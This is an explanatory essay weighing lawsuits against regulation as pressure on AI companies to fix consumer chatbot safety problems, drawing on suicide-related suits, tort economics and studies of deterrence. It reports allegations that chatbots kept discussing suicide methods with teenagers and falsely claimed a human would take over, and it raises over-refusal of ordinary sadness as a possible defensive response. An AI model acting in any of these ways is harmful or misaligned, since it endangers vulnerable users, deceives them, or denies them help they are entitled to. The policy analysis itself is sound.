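# Lawsuits or regulation: which makes AI companies fix safety problems in consumer products

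## How lawsuits and regulation reach an AI product, and what counts as an effective fix

Consumer AI products are chatbots, companion apps, image generators and driver-assistance software that companies offer to the public. When one of these products hurts somebody, lawsuits and regulation can both push its maker to change it. An injured person or a bereaved family can sue for a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence for which the victim can claim money. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, an effect lawyers call deterrence. Under regulation, a legislature or an agency sets duties for every maker of a product, and officials can enforce them whether or not anyone has been harmed.

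In the United States, much of the pressure on companies to fix safety problems has so far come from lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* (2026) reports that, without comprehensive federal legislation on how online platforms design their products, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs have turned to the courts. Some settlements have brought safety changes. People disagree about whether relying on lawsuits is a good arrangement, partly because they disagree about how often lawsuits and regulation each make a product less dangerous, and how often each produces something that only looks like a safeguard.

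A hypothetical failure can show how lawsuits and regulation each put pressure on a company. A teenager tells a chatbot over several weeks that life is not worth living, and the chatbot replies warmly and keeps answering questions about suicide methods. Several families suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, allege similar failures.

### The route through the courts

The parents' lawyers begin with a complaint, which states what happened, which duties the company broke and what the family wants. They usually plead several legal theories because nobody knows which a judge will accept. Negligence means the company failed to take reasonable care to prevent a harm it could have foreseen. A design defect is a danger built into the product, here a chatbot that the company trained to keep talking whatever the subject. Failure to warn means the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not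 tell users or their parents.

Design defect and failure to warn are the core of product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm that its defective product causes. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes product liability as a mixture of strict standards, under which a plaintiff need not prove carelessness, and standards closer to negligence. The mixture differs from state to state.

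The company usually replies with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the family would have no legal claim even if every fact in the complaint were true. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is a service. Product liability covers tangible products and not services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains.

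Much depends on whether the law treats an AI system as a product or a service. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, so that one judge handles the questions they share, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 cases, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) calls product-or-service a central question in them. The judge in an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, let the design claims go forward but left the "product" question open, and the parties then settled, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* recounts.

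If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This may be the most valuable stage for the parents, because they can ask for the company's safety tests, its engineers' warnings and its figures on how many users talk about suicide. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Platform Design Litigation* describes discovery as a way to narrow the gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that fear of creating evidence against itself may lead a company to avoid studying its models' risks or writing down what it finds.

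A settlement ends a case on terms the two sides agree to, typically a payment, and leaves the legal question unresolved. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the vast majority of viable tort claims settle, and those that continue to a final judgment often take several years or even decades. By then, a chatbot maker may have replaced its model many times.

A lawsuit can win the family damages (money) or an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). Damages affect the chatbot only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to change it to avoid paying again. An injunction, or a settlement with similar terms, can require a specific change. Courts can act fast when the request is narrow. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a judge had ordered the company to keep the man's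 account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But that order covered one account, and asking a judge to order the redesign of a model that millions of teenagers use is a much larger request.

Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, reviewed nearly 100 earlier settlements and orders, from tobacco and opioids to data privacy. They concluded that money alone is unlikely to prevent future harm, especially where a company can cover the payment from its profits. This is plausible, but Tech Justice Law, one of the three organisations behind the study, represents families in chatbot cases and has an interest in broad injunctions. The study also relies on interviews and a review of what the orders required, which is weaker evidence than measuring injuries before and after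 the orders.

### The route through a regulator

Regulation applies before the teenager opens the app. A statute might already require every chatbot maker to detect signs of suicidal intent, withhold information about methods and direct the user to help. An agency may also have written detailed standards, called a code, under the statute.

The agency can act before anyone has died. After a parent's complaint, a news story or a test of its own, it can send the company an information demand, which is a request for documents that the company is legally required to answer. If the answers suggest a problem, the agency opens an investigation. This may lead to an order to change the chatbot by a set date, and to a fine for the breach or for ignoring the order. Some regimes also require companies to get permission before releasing a product.

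A regulatory duty binds every maker, including those that no one has sued, while a court judgment binds only the defendant, although its rivals may also change their products in response. But a regulator can enforce only what the rule describes. If the statute merely requires a suicide-prevention protocol, a company can write and publish one without changing the chatbot, which scholars call symbolic compliance. Regulators also tend to know less about the technology than the companies do, and rules can fall behind it. For these reasons van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to supplement regulation, though they would probably pick regulation if they had to choose one.

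A family suing an AI company can rely on a safety statute that no regulator has enforced, because courts often treat a breach of such a statute as strong evidence of negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, includes a count of negligence under California's Business Code. Unless the legislature has provided otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with safety statutes as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

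### Suits by state attorneys general

A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can enforce consumer-protection law on the public's behalf by suing a company. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, sought a permanent injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement, meaning the surrender of profits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Such penalties resemble a regulator's fine more than a family's claim for its loss. But state suits can also use the same legal theory as families' suits. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it treated ChatGPT as a defective product, The Next Web (2026) reports.

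Attorneys general can demand information too. Eleven days after Florida sued, a coalition of 42 states served OpenAI with a subpoena. It covered the treatment of minors, OpenAI's methods for keeping people engaged, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In principle, a company can correct a misleading claim by withdrawing it, without changing the product, so the terms on which such suits end matter a great deal for product safety.

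These suits could count as litigation because a judge hears them, or as regulation because public officials bring them. Choosing either label would bias the comparison before any evidence is considered, so it is fairer to report their results separately.

### Four tests for a fix

Whatever route produced it, a change to a product counts as an effective fix if it passes four tests:

1. It is on by default.
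2. It reduces harm, or at least dangerous output, when someone tests it.
3. It resists easy workarounds, and does not simply send users to another product with the same fault.
4. It lasts through new models and changes of owner.

A cosmetic fix makes a company look careful to courts, regulators or the public but fails at least one of the four criteria. A fix can be cosmetic even if the engineer who shipped it meant well.

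Safeguards should be on by default because most users keep a setting that is already on and few switch on one that is off, as Chapman and colleagues report. They also need testing, because a product can display a safeguard that doesn't work. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who are suing OpenAI over his death, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Because suicides are rare, testers will usually have to measure the chatbot's answers, which are only a proxy for deaths. A fix also has to last. The parents of Adam Raine allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT once refused outright to discuss self-harm and that OpenAI replaced this rule five days before it launched a new model. If they are right, users lost a working safeguard that they had not chosen to turn off.

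Three invented fixes for the teenager's chatbot show how the tests work. Say that the company first adds a warning banner with a hotline number above every conversation. The banner is on by default, and it will probably last, because a line of text survives a change of model. But the answers underneath it are the same as before, and the teenager gets round it by not reading it. Some users may call the number, which is worth measuring. Still, a referral and a dangerous conversation can coexist. Google, which faces a suit over a man's suicide, says that its Gemini chatbot referred him to a crisis hotline several times, as Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* reports. (One death cannot show that referrals are useless, since the people they helped do not appear in lawsuits.)

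Suppose the company offers a parental control that lets a parent link accounts, limit topics and receive alerts. It is off until a parent turns it on, so it gives no protection by default. It might work well in the homes that use it. But if a tenth of families switched it on and it stopped half of the dangerous exchanges in those homes, it would stop about 5% of them overall, assuming equal risk in every home. The true figure could well be lower, because parents who set up controls may be the ones already paying attention. A teenager can also avoid the control by opening a second account. Chapman and colleagues add that redesigns and new features can make existing controls obsolete or harder to find.

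The best candidate of the three is a retrained model that declines to discuss methods, stays in the conversation and refers the user to help. It protects everyone by default. To find out whether it passes the other tests, testers would have to run the same conversations before and after the change, including very long ones and ones where the user claims to be writing a novel. They would have to repeat this with every new model, because retraining can undo the behaviour. They should also check that the model has not become so cautious that it turns away a teenager who only wants to talk about feeling sad. If rival chatbots still discuss methods, some users will move to them, and no fix at a single company can prevent that.

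### Why the order of events proves little

Even when a fix passes every test, it is hard to tell what caused it, because lawsuits, official inquiries, bills and press coverage usually arrive together. One short Axios article describes several wrongful-death suits, a Utah child-safety bill that the White House was trying to kill, proposals in Congress and a public letter calling for AI safeguards, all at the same time.

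OpenAI's announcement of "ChatGPT for Teens" on 18 August 2026, recorded by Tech Justice Law, shows how hard it is to trace a change to one cause. In the eleven weeks before the announcement, Florida had sued and 42 states had sent their subpoena, while dozens of private suits were pending. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which gave it commercial reasons to look safe for children. Any of these could have prompted the announcement, or OpenAI could have planned the product before any of them happened.

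Timing can also mislead because a company that expects a law or lawsuit may change its product before either arrives. Stronger evidence sometimes comes from a court order or settlement that specifies the change, or from internal documents disclosed in discovery that record why managers made it. If a company adds a safeguard only where a new rule applies, the rule is the likely reason.

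## What economic and legal theory predicts

The order of events rarely shows why a company changed its product, so it helps to know what lawsuits and regulation should each do in principle. Economists modeled this long before chatbots existed, usually by assuming that a company chooses the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and expected penalties. Real companies are less calculating, but the assumption is probably most accurate for large firms with many lawyers.

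### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) remains the standard comparison. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four factors that decide which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer will be sued at all, and what each system costs to run. In *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023), Sarel applied these factors to OpenAI's chatbot, using as the main example a lawyer who relies on false information from ChatGPT and harms a client. Some of the factors apply differently when the harm is suicide or emotional dependence.

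**Knowledge.** A chatbot maker holds the conversation logs and knows what retraining would cost, while an official writing a rule has to guess. Liability leaves the decision to the company and charges it for mistakes, so Sarel counts this factor in favour of liability. That seems right for engineering but less so for research on users. A company that pays to study how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a depressed fifteen-year-old also helps its rivals, because the findings bear on their products too. Sarel thinks this free-rider problem is weak for AI. Trout (2025) disagrees in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which lists benefits to rivals among the reasons AI companies do too little safety research. A regulator could fund or require such research.

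**Ability to pay.** Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens deterrence. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, because they would lose everything they own either way. In the model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the harm. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. Under strict liability, a company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead (assuming that it is indifferent to risk as such), so it takes too little care, or none if *y* is small enough.

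A negligence rule reduces the problem, because a company that takes proper care owes no damages. Suppose a companion-app startup worth $20m has a 2% chance each year of causing $100m of harm, and could halve that chance for $0.3m a year. This would prevent $1m of expected harm a year, well above its cost. Under strict liability, the startup can lose at most its $20m, so its expected annual cost is $0.4m without the precaution and $0.5m with it, and it does nothing. Under negligence, the precaution lowers that cost from $0.4m to $0.3m, so the startup takes it. A startup worth only $5m would do nothing under either rule, because its expected cost without the precaution would be only $0.1m.

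Google or OpenAI can pay a single family's claim, so the limit on what a company can pay matters little for them outside a catastrophe. It matters far more for smaller companies. A regulator can help by requiring precautions before release, whatever the company owns. But fines after the event have the same problem as lawsuits, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

**Escaping suit.** Companies that cause harm often avoid being sued when the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. The harm from a suicide is concentrated, and chat logs can give the family unusually good evidence of what the chatbot did. But the family must still show that the chatbot contributed to the death, and some families will never see the logs. Sarel adds that an AI system may have changed by the time anyone sues, which makes its old behaviour hard to reconstruct. Hardly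 anyone will sue over lost sleep or a growing dependence on a companion app. The difficulty of suing favours regulation, especially for harms that are small for each person.

Sarel favours liability on administrative cost, because courts act only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike. Sarel adds that AI companies could move their servers to escape national rules. Both arguments are less convincing for consumer chatbots. A country can apply its rules to any company that serves people there, wherever the servers are. And because a few companies serve a large share of the users, one rule for those companies may well cost less than arguing the same questions in dozens of lawsuits.

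Sarel concludes that three of the four factors tend to favour liability, though ability to pay does so only if AI companies have enough money. Simply counting the factors is misleading because a company's superior knowledge does little good if the company does not expect to pay for the harm. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical tort, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. Chatbots have features of both. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither approach alone produces the ideal level of care, and that using both is often best.

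### Why a cosmetic fix can cost less

In Shavell's models, money spent on care always reduces risk, but a real company can also spend money on looking careful. An invented example shows when that is profitable.

Suppose a chatbot causes $10m of expected harm a year. A fix costs $4m a year and removes 80% of the harm. A warning banner costs $0.3m a year and removes none of it, but leads judges and juries to halve the damages victims recover. The table shows the yearly cost of each choice, first for society (the harm plus the cost of the fix or banner) and then for the company.

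| Choice | Society | Company, if victims recover 20% of harm | Company, if victims recover 80% | Company, at 80% with no credit for the banner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10m | $2m | $8m | $8m |
| Banner | $10.3m | $1.3m | $4.3m | $8.3m |
| Real fix | $6m | $4.4m | $5.6m | $5.6m |

The real fix is clearly best for society, but the company prefers the banner whether victims recover 20% or 80% of their losses. Even at full recovery, the banner would cost the company $5.3m and the real fix $6m. More lawsuits and larger payouts will therefore not produce the real fix by themselves. A court that gives the banner no credit does change the company's choice. At 80% recovery, the real fix is the cheapest option if the banner cuts payouts by less than about a third.

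Refusing to give the company credit for the banner is not enough either. If victims recover only 20% of their losses, the company's cheapest option is then to do nothing. The real fix costs the company less than doing nothing only if victims recover more than half of their losses.

The effect of lawsuits also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careful, so in principle the banner is no defense. Under negligence, if the court accepted the real fix as proper care, the company would pay only the $4m for the fix. The real fix would then cost less than doing nothing once recovery passed 40%, so fewer victims would need to sue than under strict liability. But the company could also argue that the banner was reasonable care. The advantage of negligence therefore depends on the court being able to tell a good fix from a bad one, which strict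 liability does not require.

The same arithmetic applies to a regulator's fines. If doing nothing carries an expected fine of $8m (the fine times the chance of getting one), and inspectors halve the fine for any company with a banner, the banner is again the cheapest choice. A rule that requires only a crisis notice is worse, because the $0.3m banner fully satisfies it. If the rule sets a test that only the real fix passes, the company chooses the $4m fix over expected costs of $8m or more. Regulators can also make up for weak detection with larger fines. A 20% chance of a $50m fine is an expected cost of $10m. Courts can do something similar with punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss.

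The example leaves out customers, bad publicity and managers' consciences. It shows that a cosmetic fix can be the profitable response to either kind of pressure, but not how often that happens.

### Whether lawsuits add anything to markets and regulation

Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that the threat of lawsuits adds little safety to widely sold products. They reasoned that companies already lose customers when people learn that a product is dangerous, and that regulators already set standards for many products. They also argued that insurance already compensates many victims, and estimated that each dollar that reaches a victim through a lawsuit costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. They accepted that the case for liability is stronger where market pressure and regulation are weak.

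John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that this was a sweeping conclusion to draw from limited evidence. They also argued that tort law, besides deterring and compensating, lets an injured person hold the injurer to account. That second argument may justify keeping product liability, but it is irrelevant to whether products become safer. The disagreement about deterrence depends on statistical studies, which the next section covers.

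How much liability adds for chatbots depends largely on whether customers can see the danger. A lonely teenager may be drawn to the warmth and persistence that make a companion app risky, and a parent who would object may never see the conversations. Press coverage helps, but usually only after somebody has died. Chatbot regulation is also new. So even by Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, liability adds more for chatbots than for cars, though it would add less if chatbots were well regulated.

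### What legal scholars propose for AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, favors relying mainly on liability. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues that people disagree too much about the dangers of AI to write good rules in advance, whereas liability grows with the harm that occurs. Weil also thinks the negligence standard requires too little of companies. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a court might check that an AI company followed standard safety practices without asking whether it should have released that kind of product at all, such as a companion app that offers minors an artificial girlfriend. Weil prefers strict liability because it makes the company consider that question itself.

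Weil's case is strongest for bystanders, who cannot switch to a competitor, whereas users of consumer chatbots have at least some market power. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make developers liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the system, so it would not cover the teenager in the earlier example.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a co-author of the van der Merwe paper, would rather extend negligence liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he replies to Weil that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

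Ramakrishnan sees two gaps in current negligence law. The law covers emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so a company might owe nothing if its chatbot foreseeably engaged a child in sexual conversation and caused severe distress. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty of care in such cases. Victims may also struggle to prove that people inside a company were careless. If a chatbot plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a minor's suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour alone.

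Ramakrishnan's most worrying point, which the van der Merwe paper also raised, is that companies may avoid testing because plaintiffs could use the results against them. Strict liability would not solve this, because proof that a company knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but by 2026 had concluded that independent experts or officials urgently need the power to check how companies investigate risks. Much of that change came from concern about catastrophes such as biological attacks, but companies have the same reason to avoid testing for self-harm risks and testing companion apps.

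Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball worry more about what courts and states will do to the industry. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Frazier argues that judges and state officials lack the expertise to set standards for a technology that nobody fully understands. Frazier wants Congress to prevent a patchwork of dozens of state laws, which would burden small companies most and might lead companies to produce paperwork instead of improving safety, an outcome Frazier calls "accountability theatre". Weil replies that strict liability has no compliance checklist for states to disagree about. This answers part of the objection, but states could still differ on damages, proof of causation and which company in the supply chain has to pay.

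Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, points out that judges and juries built much of American strict liability without a vote in any legislature, and could do the same for AI. As one compromise, Ball considers a safe harbour, which would protect companies from suits if they meet a regulator's standards or the industry's best practices. In the worked example, the company pays for the real fix if the standard requires good test results, but can gain immunity by paying only for a banner if the standard requires a written policy. Ball acknowledges that a central regulator brings political problems and that courts tend to weaken limits on liability over time.

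### When insurers act as regulators

Insurers could in theory supply some of the expertise that courts and officials lack. An insurer that pays for a chatbot's harm has a reason to inspect it, charge more for a dangerous model and refuse to cover a reckless company. But insurance creates moral hazard, because a company that no longer bears its losses has less reason to prevent them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, says insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

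In Shavell's 1986 model, if the law requires companies to buy full liability insurance and insurers can observe how much care they take, companies take the right amount because premiums fall as care rises. If insurers cannot observe care, companies take none, which is usually worse than having no insurance. Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

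Insurers can observe a chatbot's behaviour more easily than many kinds of care, because they can run the same test conversations every month. But Trout expects insurers to improve safety more for catastrophes than for product accidents and small risks, where market pressure already helps. Trout also reports that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging box-checking to avoid liability. Trout would prefer the law to require the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together, but this would do little to protect a teenager using a companion app.

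### How lawsuits and regulation affect each other

Legislatures can combine regulation with lawsuits, and each changes how the other works. In many states, for example, violating a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of injury they suffered. The plaintiff still has to prove that the violation caused the injury.

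Complying with safety regulations is not normally a complete defence against tort liability, but a legislature can make it one. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that this can be worthwhile when fear of litigation discourages innovation that benefits society. They say compliance should rule out liability entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. Sarel warns that when liability depends on regulatory duties, companies may over-comply with the rules to avoid being sued. If the rules are badly chosen, some of that effort goes into the wrong precautions.

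Congress can go further and override state law, which is called preemption. The effect on lawsuits varies by product. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that full federal approval of a medical device blocks most state-law suits over its safety, but in 2009 it let a patient sue over a drug's federally approved label. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Preemption makes most sense where a federal agency has tested the product. Without a federal standard, it could weaken the pressure from both lawsuits and regulation.

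Lawsuits can also help regulators. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs' investigations have exposed dangerous products and prompted official action in other industries, including some car recalls. This benefit shrinks if victims can win without proving fault, because their lawyers have less reason to investigate. It also shrinks when a company settles before discovery or keeps the documents confidential. Regulation can in turn counter liability's tendency to discourage testing by requiring companies to test for dangerous replies and report the results.

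The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but they do not have to prove negligence.

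The directive eases that burden with presumptions, which the company can rebut. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim can also get a presumption by showing that a defect or a causal link is likely. Proof that a product breached a safety regulation can therefore give a European family much of what it needs to win. The directive's preamble also rules out the banner defence by stating that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

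*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the directive as part of a wider move to ease the burden of proof on people harmed by AI. The EU never adopted a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased proof in fault-based claims. The directive that did pass covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a teenager's ordinary distress or lost sleep would not qualify. It also leaves older products under the previous directive, and courts may have to decide when a chatbot that changes every few weeks counts as a new product.

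## Statistical studies and experiments on whether liability deters

In theory, companies take more care when they expect to pay for the harm they cause. The size of this effect is hard to measure, and lawsuits over chatbots are too new to provide much data, so most of the evidence comes from studies of doctors, drivers, company directors and manufacturers of ordinary products.

### How researchers test for deterrence

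Researchers rely on natural experiments, in which the law changes in some places and not in others, because they cannot choose at random which hospitals patients may sue. Many American states have capped noneconomic damages, the money victims receive for pain and suffering rather than for medical bills and lost wages. Some states and countries have moved car accidents to no-fault insurance, which pays victims directly and removes some or all of the careless driver's liability. If liability deters carelessness, injuries should rise after either reform.

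A typical study compares injury trends in states that adopt a cap on malpractice damages with trends in states that do not. Suppose preventable injuries rise from 100 to 108 per 10,000 patients in the states with a cap, and from 100 to 102 in the others. The estimated effect of the cap would be six extra injuries per 10,000 patients, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption can be wrong, because states tend to adopt caps when malpractice claims are already rising.

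A study that finds no change may mean that liability has no effect, or that the estimate is too imprecise to detect one. Telling these apart is often subjective, as Courtemanche and Garuccio point out in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026). The problem is worse for rare injuries. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) notes that researchers may have to pool patients and outcomes to have a reasonable chance of seeing any effect.

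A cap may also reduce liability less than it appears to. Sharkey (2005) examined jury verdicts from counties in 22 states and found that caps on noneconomic damages had no statistically significant effect on total compensatory damages. This fits the theory that lawyers and juries make up for a cap by putting more of the award under economic losses. If total awards stay the same, doctors have little reason to become less careful, and a study of the cap reveals little about deterrence. But caps do seem to reduce the overall threat. Among the stronger studies of noneconomic caps and general tort reform, Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings of lower malpractice risk, three of no effect and none of higher risk. (They measure risk by claims, insurance premiums and doctors' own perceptions.)

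### Doctors and hospitals

Medical malpractice is the most studied area. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, summarised reviews from several fields, including one that covered eight studies of caps on noneconomic damages and the quality of care. Six found no association, on measures that ranged from deaths in hospital to complications after surgery. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that the other two found some better outcomes after caps, but they seem to have reversed the result of one, which Courtemanche and Garuccio correctly list as finding more complications in childbirth.

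Other reviews reach much the same conclusion. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) found that most studies showed no association between liability risk and the quality of care. Results were most mixed for measures such as patient safety indicators and patient satisfaction, where five of twelve studies found a significant association in at least some analyses. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial on the review, objected that it pooled subtle legal reforms with quite different measures of exposure to liability, such as claims and premiums, which may have biased the review towards finding no association.

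In the newest review, Courtemanche and Garuccio draw on more than 100 pieces of evidence and conclude that caps on noneconomic damages do not generally make patients worse off. A hospital association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, but its conclusion is close to that of the earlier reviews.

The best evidence that malpractice liability deters comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). The paper studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted caps on noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005. It compared them with 26 states that did not adopt caps in that period, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed an early version for Jotwell. Preventable hospital injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the five states with new caps, and the rise was fairly consistent across states and types of injury.

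Zabinski and Black found no similar rise in deaths. They suggest that hospitals made more mistakes, but that the additional ones were mostly not fatal. Safety also declined gradually. Earlier studies may have missed the decline because many of them looked at deaths or at the period immediately after a reform. But the injury counts come from hospital billing records, which miss many errors, and some other change in the five states could have caused the rise in injuries.

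*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used a more extreme difference in liability. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian one. Their families can sue in either case. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients at the two kinds of hospital, using other patients to allow for general differences between the hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

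Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that they also had 22% less diagnostic testing, and that the records covered nearly 12 million people. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients did worse. The result may not hold elsewhere, because soldiers are healthier than most people and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary.

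The extra testing looks like defensive medicine, care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It costs money and may do little for the patient. A chatbot maker could respond to lawsuits similarly, by adding disclaimers to every answer or making the chatbot refuse to discuss ordinary sadness. But the study does not rule out deterrence, because its outcomes included death and hospital readmission, which could miss many of the non-fatal injuries that Zabinski and Black counted.

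The standard of care the law sets for doctors may affect treatment more than the damages they have to pay. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, studied states that changed their definition of negligence. They found some evidence that treatment improved when the law held doctors to higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it got worse after states capped damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the improvement appeared in areas where care had been poor, but not where it was already good. These findings suggest that a ruling specifying what a careful chatbot maker must do could improve safety more than a larger award under a vague standard.

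Deterrence may also depend on who pays. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full award from any one of several defendants, even one who was only slightly at fault. Many states have limited this rule so that each defendant pays closer to its own share. Courtemanche and Garuccio list nine findings on childbirth, of which six show better outcomes after such limits and three show no effect. One explanation is that doctors take more care when they pay for their own mistakes rather than other people's. If so, a reform that reduces some defendants' liability can strengthen deterrence.

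### Drivers

Studies of drivers are split almost evenly on whether liability deters. Van Rooij and Brownlee count six that found between 2% and 15% more fatal accidents under no-fault insurance, and five that found no effect. American no-fault laws usually leave drivers liable for serious injuries, so they are a weak test. Quebec, by contrast, abolished lawsuits over injuries in car accidents.

*Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (Schwartz, 1994) describes two studies which found that fatal accidents in Quebec rose by 7% and by about 10% after the province removed drivers' liability for injuries. But Quebec also stopped charging teenage drivers higher insurance rates at the same time, and one of the studies attributed the extra deaths to changes of this kind, not to the loss of liability itself. New Zealand abolished injury lawsuits in 1974 and its road deaths fell, but seat-belt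 laws, helmet laws and two oil crises make that result almost impossible to interpret.

Insurance prices can reduce harm by keeping some people from driving, even if nobody drives more safely. Schwartz reports that teenagers made up 7% of California's drivers in 1980 and were involved in nearly 17% of injury accidents. By 1990, after liability insurance had become very expensive for them, they made up 5% of drivers and were involved in 12% of accidents. In both years, their share of accidents was about 2.4 times their share of drivers. Fewer teenagers drove, but those who did were apparently no safer relative to everyone else. A chatbot maker could likewise respond to liability by closing its companion app to minors instead of making it safer for them.

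Unlike software companies, drivers also have a strong reason to be careful because a crash can kill them. This probably makes the effect of liability on drivers smaller, or at least harder to detect.

### Company directors and manufacturers

The clearest evidence of deterrence in van Rooij and Brownlee's review concerns company directors, whom shareholders can sue for damaging the company. Directors can buy insurance against these suits, so researchers compare companies with more and less cover. Seven studies found that insured directors took more risks. For example, companies whose directors had liability insurance were more likely to overpay when buying other firms and to have to correct their published earnings.

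This gives some reason to think lawsuits could influence AI executives, who are also well advised and make deliberate decisions. But the victims in these studies were shareholders, and the harm was financial. Directors who plan to take risks may also buy more insurance, which would produce the same pattern without any deterrence. The research also suggests that insurers are poor substitutes for regulators. Their premiums reflected the risk of a lawsuit, but interviews showed that they did not monitor how companies behaved.

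For consumer products, the closest match to chatbots, the statistical evidence is old and thin. Van Rooij and Brownlee had to rely on a 1992 review by Dewees and Trebilcock, *The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives*. For products, the review included only two studies of deterrence and drew no useful conclusion from the available statistics.

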